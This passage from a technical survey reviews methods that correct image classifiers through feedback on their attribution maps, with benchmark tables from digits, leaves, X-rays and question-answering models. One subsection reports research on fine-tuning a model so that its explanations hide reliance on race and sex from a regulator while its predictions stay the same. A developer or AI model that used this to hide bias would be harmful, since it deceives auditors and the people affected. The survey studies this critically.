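| PGD-Ex | 67.6 | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1 | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| PGD-Ex + RRR | 96.9 | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| IBP-Ex + RRR | 96.9 | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

On the digits, combining RRR with either PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex worked far better than any method alone. The gradients suggest this is because the combination made the decoy's gradient small both in absolute terms and relative to the digit's. With RRR alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was tiny (0.0023) but still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, so the network had become insensitive to both the decoy and the digit. With IBP-Ex alone, the decoy's gradient was only a twentieth of the digit's but large in absolute terms (6.7).

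The size of the permitted change mattered on the digits, as in the tanh example. PGD-Ex alone reached 19.1% accuracy with a limit of 0.1, 74.6% with a limit of 2 and 57.0% with a limit of 5. RRR was also hard to tune, and its accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 64.1% in a separate test with λ between 5 and 1,000. Heo and colleagues chose their settings on validation images that also had misleading decoys, so tuning again relied on knowing the shortcut.

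RRR and CDEP had done much better in the six-method benchmark, with 98.8% and 97.1% on DecoyMNIST. That benchmark used a convolutional network and the small grey square with random test shades as the decoy, and it scored answers only by plain accuracy. The decoy probably explains most of the difference for RRR, because Ghitu and colleagues measured 92.2% with a fully connected network on the original squares. They did not test CDEP, so the reason for its failure is less clear. Adding CDEP to PGD-Ex did raise accuracy on the larger decoy, from 67.6% to 84.8%.

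Perturbations also had little advantage on the original squares. Ghitu and colleagues measured 89.7% for IBP-Ex and 93.1% for IBP-Ex with RRR, compared with 92.2% for RRR alone. Proposition 1 implies that perturbations should do comparatively well when the marked region is small, so the number of irrelevant features cannot alone determine which method works better.

On the leaf dataset, PGD-Ex beat RRR by 10 points in worst-class accuracy, and IBP-Ex beat it by 6. PGD-Ex did slightly better alone than with RRR, although Heo and colleagues write that the combined methods are better than their parts on all the datasets. They also tested the methods with noise added to the background. With the strongest noise, worst-class accuracy was 22.0% without correction, 34.8% with RRR and 50.8% with PGD-Ex and RRR together.

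The gains on the skin photographs were smaller. PGD-Ex with RRR raised worst-group accuracy by about 12 points but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. On Salient ImageNet, RRR raised RCS slightly but reduced ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. With noise on the irrelevant regions, RRR was less accurate than the uncorrected network (82.2% against 87.5%), while PGD-Ex with RRR reached 93.8%.

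R4, the stricter version of RRR by Ghitu and colleagues, combines the two approaches in a single term. It penalises the largest gradient on the marked pixels anywhere within a distance ε of the training example, when only those pixels change. If that gradient is at most g, changing the marked pixels by up to ε can change the output by at most gε. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound by assuming that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient changes. The gε bound does not need this assumption, which is false in general because a function with tiny, rapid ripples can have a small gradient that changes quickly.

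In the tanh example, an ε of 0.3 raises the largest gradient from 0.002 to 0.7, so the penalty can act on it. A steeper step could still fit between the two neighbourhoods unless ε is at least 0.5. R4 also has to approximate the maximum, and only Cert-R4, which computes ranges as IBP-Ex does, guarantees an upper limit. On the leaves, Cert-R4 reached 82.3% on the worst class, compared with 76.0% for IBP-Ex with RRR in the same experiments.

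### Side effects of general regularisation

Weight decay makes gradient penalties more reliable, but it does not distinguish shortcuts from true causes. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied regularisers of this general kind, though not human feedback on attribution maps. Their model is a linear layer whose inputs are concepts: known causes of the outcome, unknown causes and shortcuts. The regulariser has no information about which concepts are unknown causes and which are shortcuts.

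L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights as weight decay does, shrinks the weights on true causes and shortcuts together. In the earlier two-feature example, where x₁ and x₂ always equal the label, it gives both a weight of 1/(2 + λ). At λ = 2 each weight is 0.25, and the model still relies on both features equally. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute values of the weights and tends to set some to zero. With two identical features, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all have the same L1 penalty, so L1 allows a model to rely entirely on the shortcut but does not favour this. That contradicts Hong and colleagues' argument that L1 puts all the weight on one of the two features, which may be the shortcut.

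Hong and colleagues also state that L2 regularisation can never increase the weight of a shortcut. A small example contradicts this. Suppose the label equals a true cause U, the shortcut S has a correlation of 0.8 with U, and U and S both have a variance of 1. Without regularisation, the weights on U and S are 1 and 0. With L2 at a strength of 0.5, they are about 0.53 and 0.25, because spreading the weight over two correlated features reduces the sum of squares. The error in the proof is that it shows that certain combinations of weights shrink, then treats each combination as a single weight.

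Their experiments are consistent with the counterexample. In simulated data where the shortcut correlated with unknown causes, L1, L2 and mixed L1/L2 penalties all increased the linear model's dependence on the shortcut. The penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with known causes, which were unpenalized, so the model could use them instead. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even in that case.

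General shrinkage did not reliably remove the shortcut, but causal effect regularisation removed it in all three linear simulations. This method penalises a feature more heavily the smaller its estimated effect on the outcome. However, Hong and colleagues set the estimated effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so the method penalised the shortcut most heavily and had nearly the same information as a correct feedback mask would provide.

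### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Ross and colleagues hoped that correcting a model's explanations would correct its behaviour. Research on manipulating explanations uses almost the same losses as XIL and shows that explanations and behaviour can change separately.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three large convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. In one experiment they minimised the prediction loss plus the squared difference between the attribution map and a fixed mask that marked an uninformative area, such as the image's border. This loss is the benchmark's formula for HINT with a deliberately wrong mask. In another experiment they penalised attribution on the pixels that the original map highlighted most, much as a penalty method penalises attribution on a shortcut.

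Applying the second loss to GradCAM changed the maps as intended for at least 96% of 10,000 validation images in each network. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The changes also applied to images that the networks had not seen in training, so they had not simply memorised a map for each training image.

A deletion test on one of the manipulated networks indicated that it still used the same evidence as the original. Removing pixels in the order given by the original map affected both networks almost identically. Removing them in the order given by the new map did less damage than removing them at random. The penalty had therefore moved attribution away from the pixels the predictions depended on.

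Heo, Joo and Moon also trained a network to predict income and found that its explanations gave high importance to race and sex. After fine-tuning with a penalty on those two features, the explanations no longer highlighted them and accuracy was essentially the same. They present this as a way to hide bias from a regulator. A developer using XIL could do the same and report that the bias was gone. Equal accuracy does not show whether the bias was removed or hidden, because the network might have kept using race and sex or switched to features correlated with them. Changing a person's race and sex in the data and checking whether the prediction changes would help determine whether the network still uses them.

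Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved more generally that for any classifier, one can construct another with the same training, validation and test errors but arbitrarily different explanation maps. In the two-feature example, any weights that add up to 1, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (5, −4), give the same outputs on data where x₁ = x₂ but different gradients. This is possible because when data lie on a line or surface, the function can vary in directions that leave it without changing its outputs on the data, and gradients depend on those directions too.

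In this theorem, the test errors are equal on data like the training data. On a test set without the shortcut, the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) would behave very differently, and their gradients would correctly indicate which one uses the shortcut. The theorem shows that maps and ordinary accuracy can vary independently, but it does not rule out that maps sometimes contain information about behaviour on other kinds of data.

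These results also do not show that an honest correction usually leaves behaviour unchanged. The ImageNet networks needed the pixels whose attribution the penalty suppressed, so ignoring those pixels would have reduced accuracy. A network that relies on a grey square, however, can switch to the digit and still fit the labels. It can achieve a low loss whether it switches or keeps relying on the square, and which of these training produces is an empirical question.

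Some explainers are harder to manipulate. Heo, Joo and Moon could not change SmoothGrad's maps without losing about 10 points in top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses). SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which constrains more of the function than the gradient at one point does. Using SmoothGrad for correction, however, brought only small gains in worst-group accuracy. When Ghitu and colleagues used it in place of plain gradients in RRR, accuracy on the worst group of skin photographs rose from 63.0% to 64.6%.

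### Feedback that names a feature

A gradient penalty uses a person's correction as a constraint at one input. In discriminative feature feedback, the person, called the teacher, names a feature that the learner can check in every input. The learner predicts a label and gives an earlier example with that label as its explanation. If the label is wrong, the teacher supplies the right one and names a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks, or the reverse. For instance, if the learner labels a horse as a zebra and gives an earlier zebra as its explanation, the teacher might reply that the animal is a horse because it has no stripes.

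Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, analysed how many mistakes a learner must make in the worst case. They assume that the learner knows a set of possible teachers, each with its own labelling rule and way of choosing features. They define a number d for any such set, based on the possible sequences of questions and answers, and prove that the best deterministic algorithm makes at most d mistakes.

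Feature feedback can greatly reduce the number of mistakes a learner makes. In one example, inputs are infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and the label equals the digit at one unknown position. If the learner receives only labels, an adversary can choose inputs that force a mistake in every round. With feature feedback, the learner keeps predicting 0 and gives the all-zero sequence as its explanation. At the first mistake, the teacher names the position that distinguishes the new sequence from the all-zero one. That position determines the label, so the learner makes no more mistakes. With 1,024 possible positions instead of infinitely many, an adversary can still force ten mistakes if the learner receives only labels.

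These guarantees hold for every input, with no assumption about smoothness, because the learner discards every rule that conflicts with the feedback. Training a neural network on a mask includes no comparable step. The protocol also omits the main case for XIL, a correct prediction made for the wrong reason, because the teacher gives no feedback when the label is right. A learner that correctly labels a zebra because of the grass behind it receives no correction until the grass leads to a wrong label.

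Wrong feedback can lead to many more mistakes. If the teacher departs from the rules in at most k rounds, Bar Oz and colleagues prove a limit of (k + 1)d + k mistakes, using an algorithm that restarts whenever it has made more than d. With d = 5 and ten faulty rounds, the limit rises from 5 to 65. For some sets of teachers, no algorithm can do much better. In the example they construct, d correct pieces of feedback reveal the rule but any fewer reveal nothing, so a faulty round can waste almost a full set of corrections. Wrong feedback causes fewer extra mistakes in other problems, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a problem determine how many it causes.

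## Experiments that measure explanation and behaviour separately

The manipulation experiments showed that a training loss can change a network's attribution maps while leaving its answers almost unchanged. The researchers did this on purpose, so their results do not show how often this happens after honest feedback. In 2026 Dembinsky and colleagues tested this by planting several kinds of shortcut in one set of images and correcting classifiers in several ways. For each network they measured accuracy, reliance on the shortcut, plausibility and fidelity.

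### Three planted shortcuts

Their dataset, cFMNIST, puts a greyscale garment from FashionMNIST on a colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard image collection. A program resizes and rotates the garment, places it at a random position and saves its outline as the mask. The task is to name the type of garment. The shortcut is a coloured square in the upper left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole image. It matches the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shortcut-free test set it matches in 10%, the chance rate for ten classes.

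Dembinsky and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They compared the four objectives that Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined in *VisFIS*, a method for models that answer questions about images. The table summarises the results for ResNet18.

| Objective | What it adds to training | Accuracy when the shortcut is random | Attribution on the object |
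|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The correct label for a copy that shows only the object | Clearest gains, for squares and strong background shortcuts | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all classes on a copy without the object | Rarely improves | No consistent change |
| Invariance | A penalty on the share of attribution outside the object | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |
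| Alignment | A reward for maps that resemble the mask | Small, inconsistent gains | Large gains |

Sufficiency raised accuracy on the shortcut-free test set by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. These accuracy gains may be slightly too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ for each objective and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the same shortcut-free test set. Choosing λ this way could produce a small gain even for an objective with no effect.

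None of the objectives helped noticeably when the images contained no shortcut, and gains were small when the shortcut was weak. When gains were larger, accuracy often fell on test images with the original shortcut. Using the shortcut raises accuracy on those images, so the drop is not a sign of failure. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were combined, although Dembinsky and colleagues did not tune the four weights together.

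The networks in each comparison differ only in the added objective, so that objective causes any changes in accuracy and in the maps. Even if both improved, that would not show that better maps cause higher accuracy, because the objective could improve each separately.

The finding that invariance has a weak effect on accuracy may not fully apply to RRR. Invariance divides each map by its total, so it penalises only the share of attribution outside the object. If the gradient is 1 on the object and 1 on the shortcut, the share outside is 50%. Raising the object's gradient to 9 reduces that share to 10%, but the output still responds to the shortcut as strongly as before. RRR penalises the size of the shortcut's gradient, so this change would not lower its penalty. The invariance loss was also up to 100 times smaller than the prediction loss, and its weight, λ, never exceeded 1. Small values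 of λ already changed the maps and larger ones added little, but a much stronger penalty might have affected the answers more.

### Why it matters whether a mask can separate the shortcut

Sufficiency worked well against squares and strong background shortcuts but not reliably against the tint. The earlier two-feature example, in which x₁ and x₂ both equal the label y, shows why it works when the shortcut lies outside the object. The object-only copy then has x₂ = 0, so the model's output on it is w₁y and the added loss is (w₁ − 1)². The sum of this and the original loss, (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, where the model ignores the shortcut.

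A tint over the whole image also colours the garment. Removing the background therefore leaves x₂ = y in the copy, so the added loss is again (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and any weights that fit the original images also fit the copies. Invariance and alignment have the same weakness, because they let the network use anything inside the garment's outline, including its colour. Dembinsky and colleagues found that these two objectives compared better with sufficiency on tinted images, but mainly because sufficiency lost its advantage there.

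Tests on the garment alone and the shortcut alone gave the same pattern. Before correction, ResNet18 was more accurate on the square alone than on the garment alone, even when the square had matched the class in only half of the training images. With backgrounds and tints, it was more accurate on the shortcut alone only when the shortcut strongly predicted the class. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the garment most clearly for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but it often lowered accuracy on the garment alone too, so the network had not simply switched to using the garment.

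A mask over a region is therefore the wrong kind of feedback for a tint. A person would need to mark colour itself as irrelevant, as Rieger and colleagues did for coloured digits by setting the importance of single pixels to zero, or a program could add randomly tinted copies of each image.

### Fidelity after a successful correction

Dembinsky and colleagues found that maps do not always become more faithful when a network comes to rely on the right evidence. With a background that matched the class in 95% of training images, sufficiency raised ResNet18's accuracy on the shortcut-free test set and its preference for the garment, but fidelity fell under all six explainers they used.

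Fidelity also fell in a case that otherwise looked successful. ResNet18 had learned from images in which the square matched the class 95% of the time, and training combined all four objectives. Its accuracy rose on the shortcut-free test set and on garments alone, its accuracy on squares alone fell, and its maps moved to the garment. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had changed more than the behaviour. For example, the square might at first account for 90% of a decision and receive 90% of the map's attribution. If training reduces its influence to 50% and its attribution to 10%, the network has improved, but the map describes the network less accurately than before.

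The fidelity test, which removes pixels and records how soon the prediction changes, may account for some of the drop. A network trained on images with blanked-out backgrounds may keep its prediction longer whichever pixels are removed, which would narrow the difference the test measures. A second version of the test, which adds noise to the pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour, led to similar conclusions, so familiarity with blank areas is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

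The vision transformer followed the same pattern for accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but had less room to improve because it did better before correction. Its fidelity rose more often than ResNet18's, mostly where it had been low, but no objective was consistently best. All these tests used exact masks and artificial shortcuts, so the results are better evidence of how the objectives differ than of how much improvement to expect elsewhere.

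### Earlier evidence from chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2019, had already found accuracy and maps changing separately. They trained ResNet18 networks on chest X-rays and compared five ways of using a mask:

- RRR penalises the gradient of the log probabilities outside the mask.
- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' outputs outside the mask.
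- ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask in a copy of each image. It then penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the copy and for the original.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two sets of features apart, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable.
- Masked training uses the shuffled copies as the training images, with no explanation loss.

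One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two imaging centres. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one centre and 90% of those without it came from the other. In the test images, these proportions were reversed. The mask was the same circle for every image and excluded the edges because earlier models had often relied on the shoulder. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the masks were boxes drawn by experts. Here the shortcut was the view, which is whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

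The table gives AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the intersection over union between the mask and the brightest part of the input-gradient map. All values are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Site shortcut: AUC | Site shortcut: overlap | View shortcut: AUC | View shortcut: overlap |
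|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With the site shortcut, masked training gave the highest AUC, but its maps were not clearly better. Overlap rose slightly under one explainer and fell slightly under the other two. ActDiff improved overlap by about half but AUC by only 0.03, which is within the variation between runs. No method came close to the AUC of 0.93 that an uncorrected network reached when the site did not predict the disease. Images from the two centres may differ throughout, including inside the circle, where the mask offers no protection.

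The two measures diverged more with the view shortcut. ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while overlap fell with every explainer. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

Masked training shows how a network can improve while its maps still highlight the wrong place. The training images lack their normal edges, so the network cannot learn a shortcut that exists only there, but training does not teach it to ignore those edges either. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask may also respond to similar patterns outside it. In their experiment with synthetic crosses, the masked network also learned the right rule while its maps still highlighted the box that served as the shortcut.

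### Training settings as a competing explanation

The search for training settings makes some of these X-ray results harder to interpret. For RRR, Viviano and colleagues searched for λ between 0.0001 and 10 and selected 0.0001 on both shortcut tasks, which left almost no penalty. On the view task, RRR also had nearly the same learning rate as the uncorrected network, and its AUC was 0.21, compared with 0.20 for that network. On the site task, RRR's learning rate was about 12 times lower than the uncorrected network's, which may explain its AUC of 0.57 better than the penalty does. In a separate run with λ set to 1, RRR did not improve on the uncorrected network, scoring 0.59 against 0.64.

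The large gain from ActDiff has a similar problem. In a wider search on the view task, the chosen λ was about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than with the original λ of 1.6. Viviano and colleagues suspect that even tiny values regularise the network strongly because the pneumonia boxes are small. But a penalty multiplied by a trillionth can hardly affect training, and the learning rate was several hundred times lower than for the uncorrected network. Training an uncorrected network at that lower rate would show how much of the gain came from ActDiff. The result still shows that AUC can rise without better maps, but it is weak evidence that feature matching caused the rise.

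The gains on the view task also depended on knowing that a shift was coming. In the main experiments, the validation images had the same reversed shortcut as the test images, so the search favoured settings that removed the shortcut. When Viviano and colleagues used validation images with the training shortcut and set λ to 1, every method scored between 0.33 and 0.43, compared with 0.37 without correction. On the site task, masked training still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 without correction. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validating on images from a different environment, which does not require knowing the shortcut in advance. They also caution that their medical datasets were small and the shifts large, so the link between maps and accuracy may be stronger elsewhere.

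### Random cues in visual question answering

A corrected network may improve for reasons unrelated to the content of the correction. Replacing the person's annotations with meaningless ones tests this directly, and CDEP did poorly on such a test in the six-method benchmark. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, had applied the same test to HINT and a related method, SCR. Both methods train visual question-answering models to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider important.

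The dataset, VQA-CPv2, changes how common each answer is between training and testing. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in testing. A model that learns which answers are common, without using the image, therefore does badly on the test. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with four kinds of cue: the human importance scores, those scores reversed so that important regions became unimportant, fixed random scores, and random scores drawn again for every pass through the data.

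The uncorrected model reached 40.1% test accuracy. HINT reached 48.2% with human cues, 48.0% with reversed cues and 48.1% with either type of random cue. SCR reached 49.1% or 49.2% with each of the four types of cue. Models trained with different cues also tended to get the same questions right and the same questions wrong.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss works by disturbing what the model has learned about common answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. With HINT and human cues, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes-or-no questions, but by less than two points on questions about numbers and by 0.3 points on the rest. On VQAv2, a version of the dataset in which common answers are the same in the training and test data, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. They also replaced the cues with a loss that pushes the score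 of every possible answer towards zero. This loss contains no information about which parts of the image matter, yet applying it to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

The content of the cues influenced the model's explanations slightly and its accuracy hardly at all. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human importance scores was 0.10 when HINT used human cues, 0.05 when it used fixed random cues and 0.01 without correction. The most influential region was among the three that people considered most relevant in only 30% of HINT's correct answers.

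This experiment shows that the gain did not require meaningful cues, but not that such cues can never help, because poor cues or an ineffective loss would produce the same result. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) makes this objection. In GQA, another question-answering dataset, a common way of matching annotations to detected objects marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, although only 2.6 are. Many questions also concern things that the object detector missed, so the model cannot answer them from the right evidence even if it has learned where to look.

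### A reply with human and random annotations

Ying and colleagues responded to Shrestha and colleagues by including random annotations in their tests. They used three question-answering datasets and built a shifted test set for each by changing how often each type of question occurs. They chose training settings using data that resembled the training set, so their gains did not depend on access to the shifted data.

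On CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes and exact masks, VisFIS raised accuracy on shifted test data from 36.8% to 43.8%, but accuracy fell to 33.3% with random annotations. On the two datasets with natural images, VisFIS gained about 2.5 to 3 points, and random annotations again lowered accuracy below that of the uncorrected model. The gains therefore depended on the content of the annotations. Earlier methods, including HINT, mostly did no better than training without annotations, which agrees with the findings of Shrestha and colleagues.

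The attribution losses may not have caused the failure with random annotations, because the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives also use the annotations to change the model's input. A random mask can train the model to be unsure when the decisive object is visible. Results for individual objectives are better evidence of which one was responsible, and the table shows some from CLEVR-XAI. Plausibility is the rank correlation between model and human importance scores, multiplied by 100.

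| Training | Accuracy on shifted data (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Random parts hidden, no annotations | 39.1 | 17.3 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| VisFIS (all four objectives) | 43.8 | 22.7 |

Alignment alone gained 4.8 points, more than any other single objective. This is the best evidence in these experiments that training on explanations can improve answers. The gains on cFMNIST were small, but differences between the tasks could matter. The question-answering model receives a list of detected objects, each already summarised by another network, so an explanation assigns importance to whole objects instead of pixels. The shift is also in the questions rather than in a feature planted in the image.

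VisFIS, the most accurate method, gave less plausible explanations than the uncorrected model. Hiding random parts of the image, with no human input, achieved more than half of the gain from sufficiency. If the only comparison had been with uncorrected training, all of that gain would have seemed to come from the annotations.

Ying and colleagues examined 4 million individual predictions to explain the weak link between plausibility and accuracy. When explanations were faithful, answers were correct about 90% of the time for the most plausible explanations and about 12.5% of the time for the least plausible. Plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy when explanations were unfaithful. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. An easy question might produce both a correct answer and a plausible explanation.

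They also tested whether behavioural measures on ordinary data, such as accuracy when only the relevant objects are visible, predict accuracy on shifted data. Across models trained on CLEVR-XAI, accuracy on ordinary data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding three of these measures did not improve the prediction. The measures test how a model uses the image, but the shift changed the questions, so they may be more useful when the shortcut is in the image. Still, this result is a reason to test directly on shifted data whenever it is available.

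### The same masks without an attribution loss

Random annotations test whether the content of the feedback matters. To test whether an attribution loss adds anything, researchers need to give the same correct masks to a method without that loss. Chen and colleagues did this in 2026 for their method, which penalises the most influential regions outside a mask. One control sometimes replaced everything outside the mask with an average colour. The other placed the object on the background of a different image. Both controls then trained on the labels alone.

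The table gives accuracy (%) on ordinary test images, averaged over three runs. CLIP is an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, and ViT is a vision transformer. Both datasets contain everyday photographs with object masks.

| Dataset and model | No masks | Background removed | Background swapped | Attribution losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
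| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| Average | 64.2 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 68.6 |

The attribution losses gave the highest average and the best result in three of the six settings. On average, though, the controls achieved 70% to 80% of the losses' gain over training without masks. The losses helped most clearly on ImageNet-S with ResNet-101, where they added 2.8 points and the better control added only 0.5. With ViT on the same dataset, most of the losses' advantage came from the controls lowering accuracy.

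These comparisons measure accuracy on ordinary photographs but not reliance on shortcuts, because the test images have their usual backgrounds. Attribution and altered images are also less distinct than they seem, because the attribution losses use partly hidden images.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues also tried a penalty like RRR-G on ViT with ImageNet-S, using an explainer suited to transformers. The maps improved, with the most influential region overlapping the object in 91% of images, up from 87%, but accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.1%.

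Their trial with a phone-operating agent used similar controls but is too small to show which method works best. The agent tapped the right place in 84.6% of test tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2% when training also hid or blurred areas outside the target, 87.7% with a reward for correct taps, and 89.2% with the attribution losses. These figures are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks in which each method got one more right than the one before. Each method had only one training run. Rewarding correct taps raised accuracy but reduced the overlap between the agent's attributions and the target from 82% to 77%, so here too answers and explanations moved in opposite directions.

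Hong and colleagues ran a related comparison for ALIGN, whose masks come from a second network. Training with fixed masks from other software did better than training without explanation guidance, and training with ALIGN's learned masks did better still. This suggests that mask quality matters, but it does not separate the effect of the masks from the effect of matching explanations to them.

### Matching internal features with little training data

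Tao and Shokri (2025) report a more favourable result in *Machine Learning from Explanations*. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish two classes using 10 to 1,500 images. A person marks a part of each image that is enough to determine the label, such as a bird's beak. Training then alternates between two steps. In one, the whole network learns from the labels. In the other, a feature loss trains a single added layer to make the network's features for the full image resemble those for a copy that shows only the marked part. The method is similar to ActDiff, but the feature loss cannot alter the layers that extract the features, so it does not interfere with what those layers learn from the labels.

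One task was to distinguish two bird species that look alike except for the size of their beaks. With 60 training images, accuracy was 68.4% with labels alone, 74.9% with RRR and 86.0% with feature matching. Another task used simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. With 50 images, the accuracies, in the same order, were 59.4%, 61.0% and 75.0%. RRR did better than labels alone in only four of the nine settings with equal class sizes.

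Tao and Shokri distrust attribution maps as evidence of what a network has learned, so they tested networks on new images that follow the same rule. After training on 50 foxes and cats, the networks classified heads shown without bodies. Accuracy was 58.7% for networks trained with labels alone and 77.2% for those trained with feature matching. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to use the shape of the head, because the images showed nothing else.

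Feature matching only partly protected against shortcuts. When Tao and Shokri added a square to 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, in a corner of the image that indicated the class, accuracy on clean test images fell from 83.7% to 60.1% with labels alone and from 90.3% to 72.8% with feature matching. On the bird photographs, coloured squares did not reduce accuracy even with labels alone, so the high accuracy of feature matching there is not evidence that it resists shortcuts.

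The experiments also leave open which part of the method helps. Tao and Shokri compared feature matching with label-only training and RRR, but not with networks that learn directly from the labels of the masked copies. That simpler method had the highest AUC on the X-rays with the site shortcut, and it might achieve much of the gain on the birds.

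## Tests on real images without planted shortcuts

Nobody knows the extent of a shortcut that was in the images from the start, or how well it predicts the label. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, skin markings, pen annotations and scanner artefacts among the features that can correlate with a diagnosis but have no medical meaning. A person can draw a mask around a pen mark, but a scanner artefact may also run through the tumour. One image can contain several of these features, so a model that stops using pen marks may start using staples.

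Success is also harder to measure, because a test set without the shortcut may not exist. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski and colleagues trained VGG16 on photographs of five kinds of animals and vehicles. Some horse photographs, and no others, had a line of text in the bottom left corner naming their source. After correction with RRR, the attribution maps no longer highlighted the text, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The horse photographs in the test set had the same text, so accuracy may have fallen because the network stopped using the shortcut, but the penalty may also have made it worse at recognising animals. Testing the network on horse photographs with the text erased and cat photographs with the text added would help to separate these explanations.

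Researchers who lack a shortcut-free test set can edit the test images, collect images from another source, or generate images that differ in a known way. *RoentMod* describes a method that adds signs of one disease to a real chest X-ray with no abnormal findings, then records how a classifier's scores for other diseases change. For example, if adding fluid around the lungs raised the score for an enlarged heart, the classifier might be using the fluid as a sign of an enlarged heart. The two may also occur together in real patients, so the researchers compare the score changes with how often radiologists saw both.

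### Leaf discs on agar

Schramowski and colleagues ran their main experiment on plant disease. They cut small discs from sugar beet leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and imaged each disc on five consecutive days. Some discs came from healthy plants and others from plants infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. The 2,410 samples, 504 of them healthy, were hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light from violet to near infrared. The researchers also made ordinary colour images from three of these bands.

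A convolutional network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 99% on the hyperspectral images, and another reached 89% on the colour images. The 99% was suspiciously high, since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers grouped the network's GradCAM maps by similarity and found that they highlighted large areas of the leaf for healthy discs but the agar for infected discs, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements then showed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from that under healthy ones. This is good evidence that the shortcut was real, because the measurements do not depend on any explainer.

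A plant biologist who examined the maps decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the feedback for every image was a mask of everything outside the leaf. The researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. They retrained the network from its original starting weights with a version of RRR that penalises gradients at the last convolutional layer. They chose λ by looking at the resulting maps, which avoids the need for a shortcut-free test set but means that better maps are not independent evidence of success.

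After correction, the hyperspectral network's maps stayed on the leaf and often highlighted the spots, and its balanced accuracy was 95%. On the colour images, no λ between 0.1 and 1,000 gave acceptable maps in all five cross-validation runs. Schramowski and colleagues attribute the difference to the wavelengths available. The hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that the colour images don't record, and at those wavelengths the leaf itself gives more information about the disease. Correcting a network's explanations can only redirect it to a better feature if the data contain one.

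To test behaviour, the researchers replaced the background of every hyperspectral test image with a uniform fill. The table gives balanced accuracy (%).

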